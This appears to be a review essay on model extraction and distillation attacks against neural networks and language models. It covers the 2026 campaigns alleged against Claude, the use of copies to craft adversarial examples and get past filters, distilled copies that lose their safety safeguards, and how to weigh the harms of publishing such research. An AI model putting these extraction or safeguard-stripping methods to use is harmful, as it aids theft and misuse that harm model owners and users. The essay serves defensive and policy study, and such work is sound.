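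Shafran and colleagues next tested why out-of-distribution queries help. They modified the target to give its real answers only for inputs it recognised with confidence. When it was unsure, it returned plausible but wrong scores from a separate module. Against this version, the attacker's accuracy fell close to, or even below, that of an attacker who had made no out-of-distribution queries. Accuracy fell less on MNLI when the extra queries were Wikipedia sentences or strings of real words, because these resemble the benchmark's own text. Out-of-distribution queries had worked on the original models because those models' behaviour on irrelevant inputs happened to reveal their behaviour on relevant ones.

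The researchers also estimate how often a copier with no prior knowledge would find a useful input by chance. For CIFAR-10 they give a chance of 0.00001% for a random image, but this figure is unreliable because it depends heavily on a setting called the softmax temperature. They counted an image as in-distribution if the model was highly confident about it, but they first doubled the temperature, which lowers the model's confidence. At the normal setting, 59% of random images passed the same test.

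Finally, they compared copies trained on the same in-distribution examples with three kinds of labels: the target's full probability vectors, its top labels alone, and the true labels from the dataset. The three kinds of copy were almost equally accurate and learned at about the same speed. The advantage of soft labels in the cat example mattered only when the copier had little relevant data. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set plus random noise, full vectors raised accuracy from 26.4% to 47.2%. With 10%, they raised it from 81.3% to 82.6%.

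Shafran and colleagues conclude that a copier with enough relevant data is using the target as a "labeling oracle", one of several sources of labels and not always the cheapest. A copier needs either good data or very many queries. They argue that people therefore often exaggerate the practical threat, except in fields such as medicine, where labels are expensive.

The evidence for this is good for classifiers, although it generously assumes a baseline attacker who holds part of the owner's actual training set. It carries over less well to large language models. Amazon's price of four cents pays for a person to identify a frog in a photograph. A language model's "label" may be a working program or a detailed solution to a difficult problem, and a copier would have to pay an expert to produce it without the model. Shafran and colleagues treat this situation as an exception, but it is the normal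 case for language models.

Copying a language model is still expensive. Somebody has to train a capable base model first, and Anthropic acknowledges that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. The copier saves on the work of producing good examples and finding out which ones help. The size of that saving depends on how much a model can learn from another's answers, and researchers' views on this have changed.

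### From copying style to copying abilities

In an early study, *Thieves on Sesame Street!* (2020), Krishna and colleagues extracted models that their owners had made by adapting BERT, a language model that Google had published, to narrow tasks such as answering questions about a passage. Queries made of random words worked, and a copy that cost a few hundred dollars performed only slightly worse than its target. The copier also started from a published model like BERT, which had already learned a lot about language, so the queries only had to teach it the narrow task.

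General-purpose chatbots looked harder to copy. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters found the copies competitive with ChatGPT, but more targeted tests showed that the training had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the collected answers didn't cover well. The copies reproduced ChatGPT's style but lacked its knowledge, and the researchers concluded that an open developer would do better to build a stronger base model.

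Training on reasoning traces gave stronger results. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published its R1 model along with smaller open models trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems from a US mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model by large-scale reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), it solved 47%. DeepSeek had full access to R1 because it was distilling its own model, but a copier with query access could use the same training procedure on any traces it could collect.

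Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. This is close to the opposite of what Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the claim and gives no figures for it, so other researchers can't yet judge how large the effect is. But the 2023 result no longer supports the claim that distillation passes on only style.

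### The campaigns alleged in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude. It counted over 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. That month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested its models' outputs.

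Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes a June letter in which Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Anthropic said the exchanges took place between April 22 and June 5, through almost 25,000 accounts. By September, Anthropic's figures were much larger.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges counted by Anthropic |
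| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The totals are hard to compare because they cover different periods. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. Alibaba's June figure overlaps with its September one, so adding them would count the overlap twice.

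The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much of Claude's ability ended up in another model. Anthropic writes that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. In February, Anthropic described DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers, and in September it accused Alibaba of using Claude to help build its training infrastructure. These uses may all break Anthropic's terms of service, but they aren't model extraction, since no copy learns to match Claude's answers. The count also misses some distillation. SenseTime, also named in the September report, allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, which required no queries of its own.

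Anthropic also alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi sent Claude conversations between their own models and their users, then trained on Claude's responses. Shafran and colleagues found that in-distribution inputs were the scarce resource for a copier. A company with a popular chatbot has a steady supply, because its users write the kind of request it wants its model to handle. Some of the conversations sent to Claude contained names, email addresses and confidential company data. If the account is accurate, the practice harmed those users as well as Anthropic.

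The US government made its own accusation on September 8, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek acquired through distillation.

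The agencies say distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence because a company can send many queries and still owe most of its model's ability to its own work. Comparing the same model trained with and without the collected answers would provide better evidence.

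Some details in the advisory are also inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. These include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release in early 2025. DeepSeek may have used the newer models for later versions, but then the advisory's dates would be wrong.

The agencies' most specific allegation is that Moonshot trained Kimi K3, a model with openly published weights, on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, had made the same accusation in July, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Anthropic's September account of Moonshot's campaign doesn't mention Kimi K3, and the requests it describes went mostly to Claude Opus, a different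 model.

### The replies, and the case that distillation is ordinary

In July, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the White House's accusations as lacking any evidence or legal basis. It pointed to the very short time between the releases of American and Chinese models, and said that many American companies have distilled Chinese ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the response as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026).

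The argument about timing is somewhat persuasive. Kimi K3 came out on July 16, about five weeks after Fable 5, which is too little time to train a very large model from scratch on another model's answers. But five weeks is long enough to use those answers in the last stages of training, and the agencies' list of what Moonshot distilled includes two techniques from those stages, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

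China's Ministry of Commerce replied to the September advisory within a day. Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) gives its statement in full. The ministry calls distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accuses the US of double standards and of protecting a monopoly. It calls the geographic restrictions in some American companies' user agreements unfair and threatens countermeasures if the US acts against Chinese companies. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength".

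The accused companies have said less. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose story ABC News published as *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Alibaba had also not immediately responded to Reuters in June. The closest thing to an industry response came from Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who spoke to the state-run *Global Times*. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes him calling Anthropic's accusations a "kick away the ladder" tactic.

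Many American companies agree that distillation is normal. In late July, the chip maker Nvidia published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, whose first 25 signatories include Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face. The signatories describe distillation as a widely used technique for improving and evaluating models, and ask policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. They favor targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful extraction. In August, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), Meta released an open model and drew attention to its use of distillation in training.

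The accusers, Anthropic and the three agencies, all write that distillation is a legitimate technique, and Anthropic reserves the term "illicit distillation" for covert, unauthorised campaigns on an industrial scale. The two sides disagree about what happened and whose permission a copier needs. This weakens the ministry's charge of double standards, at least where American companies distil Chinese models whose owners deliberately released them for others to use. But the law does little to separate legitimate from illicit distillation. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that neither country's law has a clear, workable definition of distillation.

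### How much a new method adds

If even part of these allegations is true, companies are already copying the most capable language models with standard training methods. This requires money, a base model, chips and access to the target model. Chen and colleagues' theorem wouldn't have helped them. A reviewer who worries that a theory paper will enable such copying should be able to say which step it would make easier.

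A paper that proposes a better way to train copies needs closer review, and its authors can supply most of the evidence. The natural comparison is with plain distillation, using the same starting model, pool of inputs and number of answers. Shafran and colleagues show why the pool of inputs matters so much. If a copier has half of the owner's training data, an attack that reaches 92% on CIFAR-10 is no improvement, because randomly chosen queries do as well. They recommend focusing on copiers who hold between 0% and 5% of the training data, where a clever method can make a difference. Training another copy on true labels would also show whether the target contributed anything that the copier couldn't buy elsewhere.

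If the new method barely beats plain distillation, it adds little to what copiers can already do, and the authors can cite the small measured improvement to defend publication. If it needs only a tenth as many queries, pointing out that others already distil models is a poor defence. A campaign of 151 million exchanges would then need only about 15 million, which would be cheaper and probably harder for the model's owner to notice.

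Some papers could help a copier without improving the training, by printing techniques that get a model to reveal its reasoning. Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent Claude over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for doing this. Most failed, and the laboratory used the successful ones in a larger campaign. A paper that printed working techniques would have made this search unnecessary. That might have saved a determined copier only a little time, since the campaigns themselves involved millions of requests. A smaller group with less money and no experience of such attacks could have gained much more.

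## Judging whether publication does more harm than good

How much a paper helps a copier depends on what the copier could do without it, so two papers that describe equally powerful attacks can add very different amounts of harm. Authors and reviewers can settle much of the question of whether to publish by tracing how the method could lead to each possible harm and who would be hurt.

### Tracing a harm from method to injury

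Authors deciding whether to publish an extraction attack can begin by listing everyone a copied model might affect. For a hospital's diagnostic model, the list would include the company that built it, the patients whose records trained it, the patients it diagnoses, and researchers who want to check its results. The authors then write out each harm as a chain of events, from somebody reading the paper to someone on the list being injured. For each step, they note the evidence that it would happen and whether attackers could already get that far without the paper.

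Suppose a company has a 60% chance of working out an extraction method on its own and a 90% chance of having one if a paper publishes it. With a method, it has a 50% chance of making a good copy of the model, and a good copy has a 10% chance of exposing patients' records. The overall chance of exposure is 3% without the paper and 4.5% with it, so publication adds 1.5 percentage points. A reviewer who attributes the whole 4.5% to the paper overestimates the risk it adds by a factor of three.

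Nobody has reliable figures for a real case, but the exercise shows which facts would change the answer. For example, if the company has no chips to train a copy on, the 50% falls to almost nothing, and so does the harm the paper adds.

### Lost investment for the model's owner

A model's owner can lose customers when a rival copies the model and sells the copy. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that Chinese companies that distil American models on an industrial scale develop their own much faster and more cheaply. This is evidence of what copiers gain, but owners may lose more or less than that. Some customers of a cheap copy would never have bought the original, and those who switch benefit from the lower price. Society loses if companies stop investing in models that rivals can easily copy, which is plausible but much harder to measure than the number of fraudulent accounts.

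An attack can also expose an owner's secrets without copying the whole model. The last-layer attack by Carlini and colleagues reveals a language model's width, which often correlates with its total number of parameters. OpenAI and Google had deliberately left such details out of their technical reports.

Extraction with the owner's permission is not theft, although many discussions count every extraction as theft. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines adversarial distillation as systematic and unauthorised, so permission matters under that definition. Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's permission to extract the last layers of its models, and a company that extracts its own model to test it steals nothing. Calling unauthorised extraction theft is also contentious. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether distillation is theft or just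 learning if nobody can hold copyright in a model's outputs.

Researchers can make the opposite mistake and assume that good intentions make an extraction harmless. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), which proposes standards for evaluating these attacks, warns that stealing a model may destroy its owner's intellectual property even when the purpose is scientific. The researcher also ends up with a copy that somebody else could steal. Carlini and colleagues deleted all the data from their attack.

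### Leakage about people in the training data

Extraction can harm the people whose data trained a model if someone analyses the copy, learns a fact about a person, and uses it against them. There is good evidence that the analysis can reveal private information. *Extracted BERT Model Leaks More Information than You Think!* (2022) found that an extracted language classifier made it much easier to infer private attributes, even when the attacker had few queries or sent text unlike the training data. Strong defences against extraction didn't prevent the leakage.

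A reviewer should still ask whether the attacker needed a copy of the model. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) recovered a person's full name, address and phone number by directly attacking GPT-2, an openly available model. This shows that language models can leak personal data, but it isn't evidence that model extraction makes the leak worse. Tramèr and colleagues' face-recognition experiment is better evidence, because extracting the model first took about a twentieth of the queries that a direct attack would have needed.

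The last link, from extraction to actual harm, has the least support. These experiments show what an attacker could learn, but none documents harm to anyone as a result, partly because researchers choose targets to avoid causing it. The GPT-2 study, for instance, used a model trained on text from the public internet. The lack of documented harm is therefore little reassurance to a hospital, whose patients' records are private and which could not tell if someone had analysed a copy of its model.

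### Using a copy to fool the original

Adversarial examples are inputs altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets them wrong. They are easier to find with a model's parameters than with queries alone, so an attacker can search for them on a copy and then try them on the original. Researchers say an example transfers if both models get it wrong.

Adversarial examples that fool a perfect copy should nearly always fool the target too. Jagielski and colleagues found a transfer rate of 100% for every functionally equivalent copy they extracted from small image classifiers. Copies that only match the target's labels are less useful. *Army of Thieves* (2023) copied an image classifier by distillation. When the copy's architecture differed from the target's, between 52% and 60% of the examples transferred, even though the two models agreed on most ordinary photographs.

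*Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) compares copies of an ordinary neural network with copies of one whose units communicate in brief pulses. The copies reproduced both targets' labels on natural inputs equally well. But in 9 of 12 comparisons, fewer adversarial examples transferred from copy to target for the pulsing network, with an average difference of about 10 percentage points. High fidelity on test data alone therefore doesn't show that a copy would help someone fool the original, and authors worried about this harm should measure transfer directly.

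An attacker can also skip extraction and use some other model as the stand-in, so the harm that extraction adds is the difference between how often a copy's adversarial examples fool the target and how often those from the best downloadable stand-in do. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested stand-ins that their developers had trained to resist attack, and found that a stand-in's own resistance did not predict how well its adversarial examples transferred. *Army of Thieves* compared its extracted copies with publicly available generators, and examples made on the copies transferred better. For text, *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (2021) describes how an attacker with an extracted model can fool the original more often.

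How much harm an attack can do depends on what the model is used for. Fooling a handwritten-digit classifier hurts nobody, but fooling a malware filter can let an attacker into a company's network.

### Copies that lack the original's safeguards

Developers usually train language models to refuse dangerous requests. Someone who copies a model by asking it only harmless questions gets no refusals to train the copy on. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) tested how such a copy responds to harmful prompts. They sent 48,000 ordinary medical questions to Meditron-7B, a medical language model, and trained an open general-purpose model on 25,000 of the answers, at a cost of about $12. They then gave 50 harmful prompts to the copy, to Meditron-7B and to the open model as it was before this training.

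| Model | Unsafe answers to 50 harmful prompts |
| --- | --- |
| Open model before training | 46% |
| Meditron-7B (the target) | 66% |
| Copy | 86% |

The copy was clearly worse than the model it started from. But the target failed on two thirds of the prompts, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to strong safeguards.

It's also unclear whether copying itself makes models less safe. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless data made all three of its student models less safe on most benchmarks, but it cites earlier work in which ordinary further training had the same effect. Training an open model on medical textbooks might therefore weaken its safeguards too. To isolate the effect of extraction, researchers would have to train the same starting model on equally good answers from another source.

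Training a model on a safer model's answers can fail to make it safer, even when that is the goal. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained smaller models on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to make them resist jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Jailbreaks worked on o1-mini only 3.1% of the time, yet the smaller models became easier to jailbreak after the training. For one, a Llama model, the jailbreak success rate rose only from 12.5% to 13.9%, a change that was not statistically significant across repeated runs.

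A copied model can partly inherit its teacher's caution, or lack of it. *Imprinting* (2026) distilled students from teachers with different attitudes to harm. Students of a harm-accepting teacher chose a harmful tool more often than students of a harm-avoiding one, and safety training after distillation did not remove the differences between students of different teachers.

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that illicitly distilled models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, and in September that the safeguards do not transfer. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), from October, makes the more defensible claim that companies have in practice released distilled models without proportionally robust safeguards. That claim is about what companies have done, and they could choose to add their own safeguards. Some of Anthropic's protections are also separate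 classifiers that check requests to Claude, and a copier can't reproduce those by training on Claude's answers.

A copied model without safeguards adds danger only if it can do something harmful that criminals can't already do with downloadable open models. The harm is therefore serious for copies of the most capable models and slight for a copy of Meditron-7B, whose developers published its weights.

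### What defenders, users and outsiders gain

The benefits of publication also depend on a series of steps. A paper protects a service only if the service's owner learns something new from it, has a fix available and applies the fix. All three steps happened with the last-layer attack, since both OpenAI and Google changed their services in response.

A paper can also show defenders that their tests are misleading. Developers usually judge a defence against distillation by training a copy on the defended model's answers and testing it immediately. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues trained their copies further with reinforcement learning, as a real copier might, and some defences that had seemed effective failed. A company that relied on the usual test might otherwise have kept an ineffective defence for years.

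But the same paper also contains information that is valuable to copiers. Javaheri and colleagues found that simple attacks on existing services improved a copy's reasoning as much as more sophisticated attacks that recover complete hidden reasoning traces. A copier who reads this may skip the sophisticated attacks.

Publication lets users learn what a service exposes. Tramèr and colleagues' results mattered to anyone who had trained a model on a cloud platform with their own data and charged others to query it. The platform's owner might already have understood the risk, but a small business selling predictions from its customer records probably didn't.

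Outsiders can use extraction to audit a closed model. Suppose an auditor suspects that a lender's model penalises applicants from certain neighbourhoods. If the model is a logistic regression with 40 features and returns unrounded probabilities, the auditor can recover every weight, including the one on neighbourhood, with 41 queries. The auditor wants fidelity rather than accuracy, because the copy must reproduce the lender's mistakes for the auditor to find them. Two applications that differ only in neighbourhood would be enough to settle this particular suspicion, so extraction is most useful to an auditor who doesn't know in advance what might be wrong.

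### How researchers describe the effects of attacks

Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) argue in *Adversarial for Good?* that researchers overlook benefits like this because they assume attackers are the villains. The team examined 91 papers on attacks and defences from NeurIPS 2020, the first year the conference required a broader impact statement, and found that 88 included one.

| What the statement did | Number out of 88 |
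| --- | --- |
| Mainly restated conclusions or future work | 58 |
| Discussed at least one negative effect | 45 |
| Named a security risk, such as misuse of the attack | 23 |
| Considered the ethics of doing the research itself | 5 |
| Treated resistance to attack as good in any context | 62 |
| Treated attackers as bad and defenders as good | 38 |
| Rejected that view of attackers and defenders | 8 |

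The other three papers said they were theoretical or had no foreseeable consequences for society. Albert and colleagues point out that reviewers nevertheless discussed how such papers might benefit the field. It is inconsistent to credit a theorem with future benefits while treating its future harms as too remote to mention.

The study covers model stealing but offers limited evidence about extraction in particular. The researchers picked papers by searching titles for words such as "attack", "robust" and "steal", and none of the titles they list mentions model stealing. The search would have missed a title like Chen and colleagues'. The four researchers also classified the statements themselves and settled disagreements by discussion.

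Their argument doesn't depend on the counts. If a government uses face recognition to track protesters, an attack that defeats the system protects people, and making the system more robust hurts them. Albert and colleagues add that attack techniques can help outsiders test for bias or discover whether a developer trained on someone's data without consent. Most of the tools they cite use adversarial examples or corrupted training data, so extraction's value for such work is still mostly hypothetical. But their point still affects the assessment, because whether a successful attack counts as a harm or a benefit depends on who is using the model.

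### When disclosure favours attackers

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) followed a dispute over GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in stages for fear of misuse. Critics of the delay borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers normally publish software flaws after warning the maker. Shevlane and Dafoe agree that this practice often works for software. The maker can usually write a patch within weeks and send it to every user automatically, and attackers might well have found the flaw anyway.

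Flaws outside software can be harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key to one of its doors. There was no simple and complete fix except replacing the lock system in each building. Shevlane and Dafoe fear that much AI research is more like the lock case than like software, because AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. They tentatively conclude that publication will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases.

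In their framework, how much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. How much it helps defenders depends on whether a solution exists and how difficult it is to spread. For model extraction, some of these factors favor publication and others weigh against it.

| Question | Recovering a language model's last layer | Distilling a language model |
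| --- | --- | --- |
| Can owners fix it? | Yes, by restricting how customers combine two features | Only partly, since copiers can train on any useful answer |
| How quickly? | Before the paper came out | Owners and copiers were still adapting to each other in late 2026 |
| Who has to act? | The few services that offered both features | Every company with a model worth copying |
| Could attackers find it alone? | Probably, since other researchers did | They already have |

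In one respect, extraction is closer to a software flaw than to Shevlane and Dafoe's examples of AI misuse. The weakness is in a service that one company runs, and the company can change the service for everyone at once. But distillation exploits the quality of the service's answers. The company can't remove that, so it can only make copying slower and more expensive.

Anthropic said in October that new methods appeared to have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but the copies' capabilities may not fall by as much. One per cent of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would still be about 1.5 million, more than the roughly 800,000 examples on which DeepSeek trained its small reasoning models. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also says that distillation brought significant gains in the company's own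 experiments with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected.

Copiers can also switch to other models. According to the same report, Zhipu stopped trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model and turned to an older Claude model and another company's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker. If a paper helps one company fix its service, attackers may therefore move to companies that haven't read it.

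The main disagreement is often about whether attackers would discover a method by themselves. Carlini and colleagues write that the flaw they found exists "whether or not we report on it", and note that Finlayson and colleagues discovered it independently at about the same time. This is good evidence that skilled people could find it. However, Finlayson's group were academics, and Shevlane and Dafoe warn that such skill may be rare outside the research community.

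They also warn against looking only at the most capable attackers. The people who gain most from a paper are in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", able to use a method but not to invent it. A large AI company can invent its own ways to distil a model, and a lone amateur can't afford to train a large copy. A small company with a few chips and one good engineer is in between, so it's the reader to consider when judging a paper about distillation.

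Researchers often defend publication by saying that someone else would soon publish the same thing, or that their paper adds only a little to earlier ones. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude both arguments. They want researchers to choose the policy they would like the whole field to follow, since a field in which everyone makes these excuses will publish anything. This is a serious objection to judging each paper only by what it adds. Between 2020 and 2026, successive papers on extracting ReLU networks each removed an assumption. Each contribution was small, but together they led from attacks that needed every digit of a model's output to attacks that need only labels.

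But ignoring the earlier literature altogether would mean blaming a paper for knowledge that is already public and can't be withdrawn. It seems best to estimate what the paper adds, then consider separately where its line of research is heading. If the next few small steps would produce a cheap attack on services that have no fix for it, the authors should discuss that now.

Newer work is divided on how much to reveal. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* warns that releasing code may make attacks easier, but also asks authors to describe their threat model, experiments and evaluation fully so that others can check them. Javaheri and colleagues make the strongest recent case for openness, arguing that an unrealistic threat model gives "a false sense of security". In September, Anthropic took a middle course by publishing only a small sample of the techniques that copiers had used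 against it. This protects its service but makes its claims harder for outsiders to verify.

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework covers only the security benefits of publication. A paper that slightly helps attackers might still be worth publishing for what it teaches about how neural networks work.

### A theorem and an attack on a live service

The theorem by Chen and colleagues and the last-layer attack by Carlini and colleagues are a good test of the procedure. The theorem is far more general, but the attack worked on a commercial service and cost less than $20.

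Chen and colleagues name three harms in their impact paragraph: theft of proprietary models, leakage about training data, and adversarial examples. An early step toward each harm is doubtful, because the theorem assumes exact outputs from a very simple network and the attack could need an enormous number of queries. The step to adversarial examples is even more doubtful, since a copy with a small average error isn't necessarily accurate around the particular input an attacker wants to alter. Anyone who wanted to copy an ordinary small network already had faster methods from 2020.

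The theorem adds a method for unusual networks, including ones that an owner has designed to defeat those earlier methods. This helps an attacker a little in principle. Owners also learn not to rely on hiding a simple network's structure in narrow bumps, because an efficient algorithm can get around them. The added harm is small, the benefit is modest but real, and a company has nothing to fix before publication, so Chen and colleagues had good reason to publish straight away.

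However, that verdict should not rest on the claim that theory is harmless. The last-layer attack relies on a fact from introductory linear algebra, which became dangerous when services began returning the numbers needed to exploit it. A reviewer of a theoretical paper should ask which assumptions prevent its results from applying to real systems and how long those assumptions are likely to hold.

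Carlini and colleagues had carried out their attack, so the early steps toward harm were certain, and any paying customer could have done the same. The later steps were doubtful, since the researchers saw no immediate practical use for the layer they extracted. The main harms were the owners' loss of secrecy and the chance that someone would build a more damaging attack from this one. The benefit was unusually clear because a few companies could fix the flaw centrally, and they did so before the paper appeared. The fix made the published method much less useful against those services, while other developers could learn from the paper which features not to combine.

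In this case, whether publication did more harm than good depended on its timing. If the researchers had published as soon as the attack worked, they would have given every reader a cheap attack on services that were still exposed, before the owners could respond. If no fix had been possible, waiting would have achieved little, and they would have had to consider leaving out the details that made the attack practical. The theorem, by contrast, would have been about as safe to publish a year earlier or later.

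## Testing live systems, notifying their owners and choosing what to release

Chen and colleagues proved their theorem without querying anyone's model, so they had no owner to ask for permission. Authors who test an attack on a real model have to choose whose model to use, check what the law allows, and decide whom to tell about the result and how much to release. The choice of model comes first because the legal risks and the duty to warn someone depend on it.

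### Choosing a model to attack

Authors who attack a model they trained themselves know all its parameters and can measure exactly how closely their copy matches it. If the training data are public or artificial, nobody else is at risk. But these authors can also make the target easy to extract, sometimes unintentionally, for instance by using random data. Success on such a target shows that the method works on some model that meets its assumptions, which is usually all a theoretical paper needs.

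A harder test uses a model that somebody else trained and published. Researchers can run it on their own computers, behind a program that imitates a commercial service by returning, for example, only the five most likely tokens. They can still compare the result with the true parameters, and they expose nobody, since anyone can download the same model. Carlini and colleagues tried their last-layer attack on six open models before trying it on commercial ones. The typical error in a recovered weight was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialised model.

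Comparing an attack's results with the true scores also reveals weaknesses that theory doesn't predict. One version of the attack should have recovered five scores per query, compared with four for a simpler version. When Carlini and colleagues checked it against the true scores, it needed 0.64 queries per score instead of the simpler version's 0.25 and was only half as precise.

A simulated service can reproduce only what its builders know about the real one. The basic last-layer attack sends one token, receives one and learns four scores, so it should use half a token per score. But GPT-3.5 Turbo added seven tokens to every exchange, so the attack used 2.25 tokens per score, four and a half times as many. Providers also monitor for abuse, withdraw features without warning and limit how fast customers can send queries.

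Only a live test can prove that a particular service is vulnerable, but it may not prove that the recovered numbers are right, because an outsider has nothing to compare them with. Carlini and colleagues needed OpenAI's confirmation before they could report that the widths they found were exact. A copy made by distillation is easier to check from outside, since anyone with query access can measure how often it agrees with the original.

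Live tests can also put people other than the owner at risk. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues describe how two security researchers copied the model behind Proofpoint, a commercial email filter. They attacked the copy offline until they knew how to fool it, then wrote emails that got past the real filter. The vulnerability exposed everyone whose inbox Proofpoint protected. It was the first exploited vulnerability in a machine learning system to enter the US National Vulnerability Database.

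Fewer parties bear the loss when the target is an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers that a search engine can compare. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes copying commercial models of this type, with guidance from three colleagues on the ethics of model stealing. Outside advice is useful but can't replace the owner's consent.

Researchers can sometimes test a real interface by uploading their own model to a commercial platform and trying to extract it through queries. This avoids attacking a company's model, but the platform's terms still apply.

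Carlini and colleagues attacked only five commercial models, all OpenAI's, because they could not get permission in advance for any others. On three of the five, they found only the width, to protect the weights. Nine of the fourteen researchers worked at Google DeepMind, yet they report no extraction from a Google model. They based their claim that Google's PaLM-2 was vulnerable on the features its service offered and on Google's later decision to change them. This is weaker evidence than a recovered layer, but it was enough to justify a warning.

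### Contracts and computer-misuse law in the United States

Most services have terms of use that restrict copying. Siva Kumar and colleagues based their legal analysis on Google's terms, which barred customers from reverse engineering the service, keeping permanent copies of its content or creating derivative works from it. A researcher who breaks such terms can face a breach-of-contract claim under US state law, even if the research is useful.

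The main US computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), carries heavy criminal penalties and lets people sue over losses caused by a violation. Siva Kumar and colleagues examined eight kinds of attack on machine learning systems under two of its provisions, one of which forbids damaging a computer by sending it code or commands. They thought model extraction was unlikely to violate that provision, because the attacker only sends queries and reads the answers, which leaves the system intact.

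The other provision forbids a user to "exceed authorized access" to a computer and obtain information. In 2020, US appeals courts disagreed about what this meant. Courts covering Illinois, Massachusetts and Texas, among other states, held that a user could exceed authorised access by breaking an agreement or a policy. Siva Kumar and colleagues thought extraction could be a violation on that reading, since a court might treat it as reverse engineering. Courts covering New York and California required the user to get around a technical barrier, which a customer who only sends queries doesn't do.

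Siva Kumar and colleagues predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrow reading in *Van Buren v. United States*, and in June 2021 it largely did. A police officer had taken money to search a database he was allowed to use. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the law covers people who enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, not people who misuse the parts that are open. It didn't decide whether a contract alone can close off part of a computer, so terms of service may still matter.

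US federal prosecutors have become more lenient too. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) quotes a Justice Department policy from May 2022 under which they "should decline prosecution" of good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) concludes that researchers in the US still face legal risk from the CFAA, from copyright law's ban on bypassing technical protections and from terms of service, but that they understand these risks better than they used to, and that some have shrunk considerably.

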